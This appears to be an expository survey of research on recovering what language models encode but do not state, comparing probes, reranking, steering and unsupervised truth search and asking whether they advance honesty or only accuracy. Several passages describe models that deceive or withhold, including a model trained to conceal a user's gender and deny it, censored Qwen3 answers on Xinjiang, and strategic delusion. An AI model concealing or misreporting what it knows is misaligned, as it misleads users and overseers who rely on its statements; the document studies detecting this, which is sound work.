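# Recovering What Language Models Know but Do Not Say: Alignment Progress or Capability Gain?

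## What does it mean for a language model to know something it does not say?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer a question wrongly even though the numbers they compute while answering contain enough information to identify the right answer. The knowledge gap is the difference between what researchers can recover from those numbers and what the model states. Several groups have built methods that close part of this gap, and they usually report their success as a higher score on a test of factual questions. Others use much the same methods to try to make AI systems honest. Whether the methods are better described as improving accuracy or honesty depends on what it means for a model to know something and why the model doesn't state it.

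### From hidden states to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through many layers in turn. Each layer first brings in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then runs the result through a small neural network. The list a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state, and in real models it has thousands of entries. The next word depends only on the last token's hidden state at the last layer, so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that hidden state. The model converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability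 and "banana" a very low one.

To produce a whole answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Always taking the likeliest token is greedy decoding. Drawing tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, is sampling, and it can give a different answer on every run. The chance of drawing a particular answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the chances of its tokens:

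P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

No step compares the answer with the facts. The probabilities come from training, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as having two stages. The model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, often trillions of words. Developers then train it on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked. So an answer can be wrong because the hidden states lack the right information, or because they contain it but the model instead produces text that sounds likely or that people tend to like.

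In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. "Volvo Buses" never came up in a thousand samples.

### Probes, reranking and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues ran pairs of questions and candidate answers through the model, kept the hidden state for each pair, and fitted a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, turned into a probability) to tell correct pairs from incorrect ones. They kept the test facts out of the probe's training data, so it could not have learned from that data who makes the B58. The probe scored "Volvo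 Buses" highest at 0.47, followed by "Volvo" at 0.08. "BMW", the model's own top answer, got 0.02.

Reranking uses such scores to get better answers. It samples many answers from the model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Here it would replace "BMW" with "Volvo", which counts as correct. It could not return "Volvo Buses", because the model never generated that answer.

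Steering changes a model's hidden states while it is writing. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried one version in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They took the difference between the average hidden states for two contrasting sets of text, such as honest and dishonest text, and added it at a layer halfway or three quarters of the way through the model.

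Millière and Buckner point out that decoding information from a model's hidden states with a probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model relies on it. Steering tests this directly by changing the states and observing the output. For instance, when other researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's hidden states, the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

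### Accuracy, honesty and truthfulness

Let T be the fact, B what the model believes and S what it states. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use these three to separate lying from error. The distinctions themselves go back to *Truthful AI* (2021) by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who wrote them as rules that must hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
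- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

Ren and colleagues call the last property accuracy. For the question about the bus, T is "Volvo", and the possible cases are these:

| Belief (B) | Statement (S) | Accurate? | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Volvo | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo | BMW | yes | no | no |
| BMW | BMW | no | yes | no |
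| BMW | Volvo | no | no | yes |
| BMW | Stellantis | no | no | no |

A user sees only S, so they can't distinguish a model that believes "BMW" and says so from one that believes "Volvo" but says "BMW". Both would get the quiz question wrong. Better information would fix the first model's error but not the second's, because the second model already has the right information. The table also includes a model that believes "BMW" but says "Volvo", which gets the question right while misreporting its belief.

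Evans and colleagues concluded that regulators should hold AI systems to truthfulness first, because anyone who can establish the truth can check what a system says against it without settling what the system believes. They also saw a loophole in requiring only honesty. If training rewards a false statement and punishes dishonesty, a model can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this strategic delusion, and a model that did it would pass an honesty check.

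Silence breaks none of the three rules, so a system that has no beliefs and never states anything satisfies all of them. A mismatch between S and B is also not always a lie. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something other than B, intending a receiver to believe it, and their benchmark counts only outright falsehoods, not omissions.

### What "belief" can mean here

All of this depends on B, and there is no agreed way to find it. Evans and colleagues took no firm position on how to do so, but they expected a good method to ascribe beliefs that predict what a system does when it acts competently and that correspond in some natural way to its computations.

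One approach defines belief by behaviour alone. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their responses. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they made 16 differently worded requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet, and then tried to explain all the responses with one hidden number per case. For highly capable models, the number inferred from some of the responses correctly ordered the others in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. The results were much worse for weak models, so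 attributing beliefs is more useful for some systems than for others.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to examine a model's internals, since researchers can read and alter every number in an open model. They set four tests for an internal representation to count as a belief. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a claim does not change whether it is represented as true. It should work in the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. Accuracy alone is a weak test. In earlier work, the two found that probes scoring above 80% on common facts fell to between 40 and 60% once the researchers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not elsewhere.

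In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. They implanted false facts in models, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and tested whether the models used each fact in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally the way they represent true statements. Models that were only given the claim in a persuasive prompt used it in tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Training on thousands of synthetic documents produced something much closer to ordinary knowledge. A model's repeating a claim, or even acting on it, is therefore weak evidence that the model believes it.

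Some philosophers and computer scientists reject talk of language models "knowing" or "believing" things. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that such words can lead people to see these systems as more human than they are. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that because models are trained to predict tokens, any beliefs they have would be about statistical correlations between tokens, not about buses or Paris. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth at least some of the time because it helps them do that. The reply seems right, but it only shows that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to finding that they do not.

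For most purposes, we don't need to settle this dispute. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for, roughly, the beliefs that make sense of a system's behaviour, whether or not they are beliefs in some deeper sense. B can stand for those, but we still have to decide where to look for them. If Gemma is asked about the B58 in a neutral tone, it will most likely answer "BMW". If we take that answer as its belief, the answer is an honest error, but if we read B from the probe, the model believes "Volvo" and the same answer is a misreport.

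### Recall failure and withholding

The Volvo case seems an odd example of dishonesty because nobody had any reason to hide who makes the bus. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) treats errors of this sort as a problem of access, in which the model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

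Calderon and colleagues define encoding and knowing in measurable terms. A model *encodes* a fact if it gets the fact right more than half the time in at least one of two prompts that recreate the passage where the fact originally appeared. It *knows* the fact only if it also answers correctly more than half the time on each of four test questions, two in each direction. They reserve "recall failure" for facts that a model encodes but cannot produce reliably even when it reasons before answering. The term is also useful for any case where a model has stored a fact and has no incentive to hide it, but does not produce it when asked. Such cases are common. The best models they tested encoded nearly every fact but could not recall a quarter or more without reasoning first.

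A model withholds a fact when it can produce it, but its training, instructions or aims lead it to say something else or stay silent. Casademunt and colleagues studied Qwen3, a family of Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur cultural traditions, Qwen3 usually replies that the government has always protected them, but occasionally it describes the restrictions. A detailed account that matches the record is unlikely to be a lucky guess, as a correct one-word answer might be, so Qwen3 very probably knows about the restrictions and its training suppresses that knowledge.

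In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to withhold something it had learned. They trained it on questions about health and daily life whose answers all presupposed a female user, and also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. The model gives advice that fits a woman but, when asked directly, replies that it has no information about gender, so its advice and its denial cannot both reflect what it has learned.

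A model may give the same wrong answer because it lacks the fact, cannot retrieve it or is hiding it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) stresses that outputs alone do not reveal whether a model is concealing an answer or has none. This limitation is a large part of the appeal of studying hidden states.

### Progress on honesty, or a better quiz score?

When a method recovers facts that a model did not state, does it help make future AI systems honest, or does it only make current ones more capable?

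People who see alignment progress worry about systems that know more than they say. Cywiński and colleagues write that access to a model's knowledge, including what it does not verbalise, "would be an important affordance for AI safety". On this view, a tool that reads the right bus manufacturer out of Gemma is an early version of one that could read a fact out of a system that is concealing it, and it makes sense to build it while mistakes do little harm. A broader definition of honesty also supports counting this work as alignment progress. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, require an honest model to recognise what it knows and express it faithfully. By that definition, a model that holds the right answer internally and fails to give it is dishonest whatever the reason, and closing the gap is honesty work.

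People who see a capability gain would say that the Volvo model was never hiding anything, so fixing its answer makes it more accurate but no less willing to mislead. Calderon and colleagues likewise describe the benefit as more factual answers from knowledge that models already store. Ren and colleagues go further and criticise "safetywashing", which means presenting improved capabilities as evidence of safer behaviour. They were criticising tests that reward factual accuracy but are treated as tests of honesty, and the criticism applies equally to a probe whose only demonstrated effect is a higher trivia score. People who hold this view also argue that developers want that higher score anyway and will pay for it without help from safety budgets.

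Part of this disagreement is over the definition of honesty, since Li and colleagues' definition includes the Volvo repair and Ren and colleagues' does not. Experiments can settle the rest, which is whether a method that gets Gemma to say "Volvo" also gets Qwen3 to tell the truth about Xinjiang, and whether the gap would have closed without that method.

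## How do methods that use internal states recover unstated answers, and how much do they gain?

Researchers have used hidden states to improve a model's answers in at least four ways. Some methods choose among answers the model has already written, and others push its hidden states towards those of true statements as it writes. A third group searches the states for a true-or-false signal without an answer key, and a fourth adjusts them so that the model picks the option a probe scores highest. The reported gains range from about two percentage points to a doubling of the score, and they depend at least as much on the test as on the method.

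### Reranking a thousand answers

Gekhman and colleagues set out to measure what a model states and what it holds internally on the same scale. For a question q, they pair every correct answer a with every plausible wrong answer b. A scoring method S gives each answer a number, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

K(q, S) = (number of pairs where S(q, a) > S(q, b)) ÷ (number of pairs)

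K is 1 when every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question to save computing time.

Gekhman and colleagues compare the probe with three scores that use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of a yes. If K is clearly higher with the probe than with any of these scores, they count the difference as hidden knowledge.

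For the Volvo B58, the candidates include two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
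| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Ranked by probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none of them, so K is 3/8. P(True) does much better. When Gemma checks "Volvo Buses", it assigns a 98% probability that the answer is correct, but it gives "BMW Group" the same score, and ties don't count. So Gemma almost never writes the right answer but can nearly recognise it, and this can be found without using its hidden states.

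The full study covered three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Its roughly 1,700 test questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had a larger model mark them. If the reference answer never came up, they added it so that every scoring method could rank it.

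They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, using one right and one wrong answer to each. They worried that a probe trained on whatever answers the model gave would learn to detect whether the model knows a topic, which is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones.

The probe gave the highest K for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its average relative gain over the best output-based score was 40%, but the gain was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Llama's gain is small because P(True) works well on it. How much "hidden knowledge" a model has under this definition therefore depends partly on how well it checks answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of this hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities.

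A 40% advantage in ranking sounds like a lot of recoverable knowledge, but the effect on accuracy was much smaller:

| How the final answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| Probe's favourite of 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's favourite, with the right answer added by hand | 32.0% |
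| Perfect choice from the 1,000 samples | 44.3% |

The probe gained 2.5 points over greedy decoding, but it required a thousand samples per question. Returning the most probable sample, without using a probe, gained nearly half as much.

The main obstacle is that all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions, so even a perfect judge would have reached only 44.3% accuracy. K can also rise when accuracy doesn't. If the probe moves a correct answer from tenth place to second, K goes up but the model still gives the wrong answer. Gemma is the clearest case, since it had the widest gap in K but gained just one point in accuracy, from 22.7% to 23.7%. Even when the samples included a correct answer, the probe ranked one first only about half the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of those correct answers, in which case there was no knowledge for the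 probe to find.

Adding the right answer by hand raised accuracy to 32.0%. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in a thousand attempts. This can't be used to answer questions, because whoever adds the right answer must already know it. But it suggests that a probe is more useful to someone who has a list of possible answers and wants to know which one the model favours internally. An auditor may well have such a list, unlike a user with a trivia question.

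Gekhman and colleagues gave better performance and reliability as the main practical reason for surfacing hidden knowledge, along with a better understanding of how models work. Their safety concern was that undisclosed knowledge might surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. Their experiments measured ranking and accuracy, and included no incentive for a model to mislead.

Other researchers have since used correctness probes purely for measurement. *LUMOS* (2026) traces facts from training data to a model's outputs. It trains a probe on one right and one wrong answer to each question and reports the average score the probe gives to right answers. This average is a looser measure than K, because it would also be high for a probe that scored wrong answers just as highly.

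A later test of reranking was less encouraging. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times before answering, and uses a probe to choose among four sampled answers. On the 39 questions where some of the four were right and some wrong, the probe chose correctly 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. Most of the groups of four included an answer with no readable result, and in 26 groups avoiding that answer guaranteed a correct choice. The surface selector also did about as well as the probe on a second set of answers without this shortcut. Gekhman and colleagues' answers are mostly bare names, so formatting probably explains little of their gain, but any reranking result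 on longer answers needs to be compared with a surface-feature selector.

### Steering towards true answers

Steering, unlike reranking, might get a model to give an answer it would otherwise never write. The best-known early version is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which used LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta that today's systems far outperform, and two chatbots built on it, Alpaca and Vicuna. The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

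The attention step in each layer has several heads that run in parallel, each bringing in different information from earlier tokens. Li, Patel and colleagues fed the model questions paired with true or false answers, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained a separate probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. This suggested that information about truth was concentrated in relatively few heads, so they changed only the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate.

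For each chosen head, they took the average output for true answers and the average for false answers, and used the direction from the false average to the true one. While the model writes, the method changes the head's output z at every token:

z′ = z + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along it, and α sets the strength of the push. The push is the same for every question, so a developer can build it into the model permanently with almost no extra computation.

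With this change, Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". Stronger steering pushes models toward such uninformative replies. Vicuna's share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%. Li, Patel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness and leave users to choose the steering strength.

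The doubling looks less impressive when steering is compared with prompting, a simpler method. When every method could use only 5% of the questions, steering raised plain LLaMA-7B from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals, raised it to 49.5%. Doing both gave 51.4%, so steering added about two points to prompting alone.

The gains were also smaller on other tests. The researchers applied the directions learned from TruthfulQA to LLaMA-7B and had it choose between true and false answers to questions from other sources. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. These improvements are modest, but they suggest that the method did more than teach the model the quirks of TruthfulQA.

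Li, Patel and colleagues wanted to correct mistakes where a model in some sense "knows" the right answer but doesn't give it. They reported a 40% difference in accuracy between their probes and the model's own answers, and described steering as a way to close the gap between "knowing" and "telling". The 40% figure probably overstates how much knowledge could be recovered, because the probe judged one answer at a time as true or false, so guessing would get half of them right, whereas the model had to write its own answer.

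They also had a safety reason for working with internal states. Training a model to please human raters can reward deception, and steering avoids that kind of training. But they measured truthfulness without separately measuring what the model believed, and they said that steering alone was nowhere near enough to ensure truthful answers.

### Searching for truth without an answer key

To find their directions, Li, Patel and colleagues needed people to label answers as true or false. That won't work for a system that knows things its supervisors don't, because nobody could supply the labels. Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, named this problem eliciting latent knowledge. EleutherAI, an open research group working on the problem, points out on its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that the usual approach is to ask the model what it thinks, which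 is dangerous if the model has learned to deceive.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that uses neither labels nor the model's answers. They called it contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
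2. Run both through the model and record the hidden states. Subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
3. Fit a linear probe that turns each hidden state into a probability that the statement is true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

The fitting process looks for the probe with the lowest average loss over all the questions:

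Loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 1.45. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". The researchers used the answer key to pick the better of the two readings in their tests, though they also sketched a way to choose without it.

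The researchers tested CCS on six models and ten question sets, covering film reviews, news topics, common sense and reading comprehension. One model had trained on most of these data, and across the other five CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after correcting for their tendency to favour one of the two answers. CCS beat the corrected figure by four points on average, but it improved T5 by almost 13 points and made RoBERTa two points worse. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS left much of the available information unused.

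Burns and colleagues wanted a method that would keep working when a model says false things, and wrote that beating the models' own answers "wasn't our main goal". Their example was agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other. Their closest test was to start the prompt with wrongly answered questions, hoping that the model would imitate them. The bad examples had little effect on most of the models, but lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on the same prompts, at 83.8% compared with 82.1% without the bad examples.

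This is the paper's most relevant result for honesty, but it is weak evidence. The researchers noticed that correctly answered examples affected UnifiedQA in much the same way, so the prompt may have confused the model instead of leading it to say things it "knew" were false. They did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

Burns explained in a companion essay for alignment researchers, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge …” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, that the larger aim was to make models honest in a way that would still work once they know more than people do. A method that never uses human labels works in fundamentally the same way whether or not humans can answer the questions, so success on questions they can answer is some evidence about questions they can't. Burns assumed for this purpose that the model isn't actively trying to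 hide its internal states. Burns also acknowledged that the experiments could not distinguish what a model believes from what it thinks a human would say.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the method's loss is not specific to knowledge. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter z, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two outputs always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero even though the probe ignores whether anything is true.

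The proof shows only that such probes exist. The linear probes that CCS fits might still tend to find truth in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested them on film reviews, which CCS could sort fairly well into positive and negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

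Real data is unlikely to contain stray instances of the word "banana", so they also tested a more natural distraction. They told the model that a character named Alice was an expert on film reviews, then stated a randomly chosen opinion of hers on each review. CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion on the question, but explained that she always answers questions about companies wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and correct answers about everything else.

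Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states. A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the hidden states still contained information about truth, but the unsupervised search found something else. In the film review experiment, for instance, they caution that the probe may be detecting Alice's opinion, or only whether the word "positive" in that opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

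There is also evidence that the logical consistency of truth, the idea behind CCS, contributes little to its accuracy. Burns and colleagues tested a method that ignores consistency. It takes the difference between the two hidden states for each question and uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This method reached 70.1% accuracy, about one point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods tend to agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would explain. When Li, Patel and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B along a direction found by CCS, its TruthfulQA score rose only from 30.5% to 33.4%. The score was 31.2% with a random direction and 42.3% with their own.

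Burns had anticipated part of the critique. He accepts that CCS might find "what a human would say" instead of what the model believes, but argues that a model will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. Researchers could then list them all and work out which one is the model's own belief. For example, a model is unlikely to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would agree with a sentence unless the prompt mentions him. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that predicting internet text requires a model to represent what many different people and groups believe, and that each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own.

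Neither side has counted these features, but later work supports Farquhar and colleagues on the practical question of whether existing methods find truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed grouping similar pairs of hidden states and normalising each group separately, to remove distractions such as "Banana" before the search begins. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) and did not think it changed their discouraging conclusions.

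Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods, including CCS, on more realistic distractions. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods became more than ten points less accurate at picking the correct solution. Extra punctuation reduced their accuracy by five points or less, and a change of tense reduced it by about two. The researchers also tested the methods on politicians' statements that a fact-checking site had rated for accuracy. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

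The one exception was a group of methods that combine many directions from principal component analysis, which helped with some distractions but not reliably. These methods loosely resemble Burns's proposal to collect several truth-like features and choose among them. Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about failures that nobody notices. Methods like CCS are meant for questions with no answer key, so a user has no way to tell when the method has found a feature other than truth.

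### Making predictions follow knowledge

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, returned to labelled answers and worked mainly with multiple-choice tests, where a probe's output is easy to compare with the model's choice. They trained two probes on the same hidden states, a knowledge probe to predict which option is correct and a prediction probe to predict which option the model will choose. The probes disagree when, for example, the model is about to choose A but the knowledge probe favours B.

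Their method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state by the smallest amount that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to the knowledge probe's. If h is the hidden state, W the weights of the prediction probe, k the knowledge probe's scores and p the prediction probe's scores, the new state is

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

When the probes agree, k − p is zero and the hidden state stays the same. When they disagree, the hidden state shifts, but only along directions the prediction probe uses. Li, Patel and colleagues added the same shift for every question, whereas Park and colleagues vary its size and direction with the disagreement. They also let the user exaggerate k, which makes the model follow the knowledge probe more strongly.

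The table shows accuracy before and after the six-layer version of the change, along with the knowledge probe's accuracy. TruthfulQA questions have four options here. BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and BBH-Algorithmic contains logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Before | After | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
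| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH-Algorithmic | 45.1% | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBH-Algorithmic | 51.0% | 53.6% | 55.4% |

Llama gained about 17 points on the tests of misconceptions and stereotypes, and both models gained a few points on reasoning. Larger models also benefit. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, for example, rose from 71.6% to 77.7% on TruthfulQA. But on most tests of ordinary knowledge, there was almost nothing to recover. The knowledge probe beat both models by 0.2 points on MMLU's science and maths questions, and by no more than that on a set of school science questions.

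This seems at odds with the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice test supplies the right answer, which the model might never generate on its own. They also chose obscure facts. Their figure is a relative difference in ranking, which translated into only a few points of accuracy in their experiments.

The large gains on BBQ may partly reflect what the probes learned from their labels. The correct option for about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined", because the text doesn't say which person did what the question describes. Llama picks that option only 13 to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probes pick it 38 to 51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama's tendency to give a definite answer overrides its knowledge. But they trained each probe on labelled questions from the same test, so a probe could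 learn that "undetermined" is often correct, whereas Llama was not given those labels.

Park and colleagues found that probes trained on one test mostly did not work on others, with some exceptions where the two tests called for similar skills. For instance, probes trained on TruthfulQA increased agreement between Llama's choices and the knowledge probe on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points. Related tasks may therefore share a signal, but the experiments give little support for a single direction that represents what the model knows across all tasks.

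Park and colleagues present KAPPA as a way to make models more trustworthy by aligning their answers with their internal knowledge. They measured accuracy on the tests and agreement with the knowledge probe, which they trained to predict the correct answer. Because they define knowledge as the probe's output, better agreement with "knowledge" is hard to separate from better accuracy.

They also checked whether the change helps when a model writes its own answer instead of picking an option. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%, made almost no difference on BBQ-Age, and slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K, from 91.6% to 90.7%. When the same model had to pick an option on GSM8K, it scored 47.8%, and the knowledge probe reached only 50.3%. Letting Qwen write out an answer, presumably with its working, therefore recovered far more correct solutions than reading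 its hidden states did.

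## Is the missing knowledge hidden inside the model, or already visible in its outputs?

Reading a model's hidden states requires its weights, which the companies behind the strongest models don't release. Output probabilities are often easier to get, and any user can ask a model to check its own answer. If these methods would have found the same knowledge as a probe on the hidden states, then the probe has improved the model's answers but hasn't shown that we can read anything the outputs leave out, which is what people hope to do with a model that hides what it knows.

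### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave 1,200 logic checks to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each check listed premises and a conclusion, and asked the model to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half were copies of those with a single change of meaning, usually an added or removed "not". The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%.

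A probe on its hidden states did far better, with an AUC of 0.964. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The checks came from 30 logical patterns, and the researchers always tested the probe on a pattern left out of its training.

This looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge, but the researchers also examined what the model computes just before it picks a word. At that point it gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The margin is the difference between two of them:

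m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = ln[P(YES) ÷ P(NO)]

If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. A margin of 3 means that YES is about 20 times as likely as NO. The margin was positive on all 1,200 checks, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Using the margin as a score, with no probe or training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887.

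Six invented margins show how a model can rank conclusions well and still answer badly:

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 5.1 | YES | YES |
| B | yes | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| C | no | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| D | yes | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| E | no | 2.5 | YES | NO |
| F | no | 1.8 | YES | NO |

With the threshold at 0, three of the six answers are right. Moving it to 3 makes five right without changing any margin. The AUC stays at 8/9, or about 0.89, wherever we put the threshold, because the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion. The exception is C and D, and no threshold can get both of them right.

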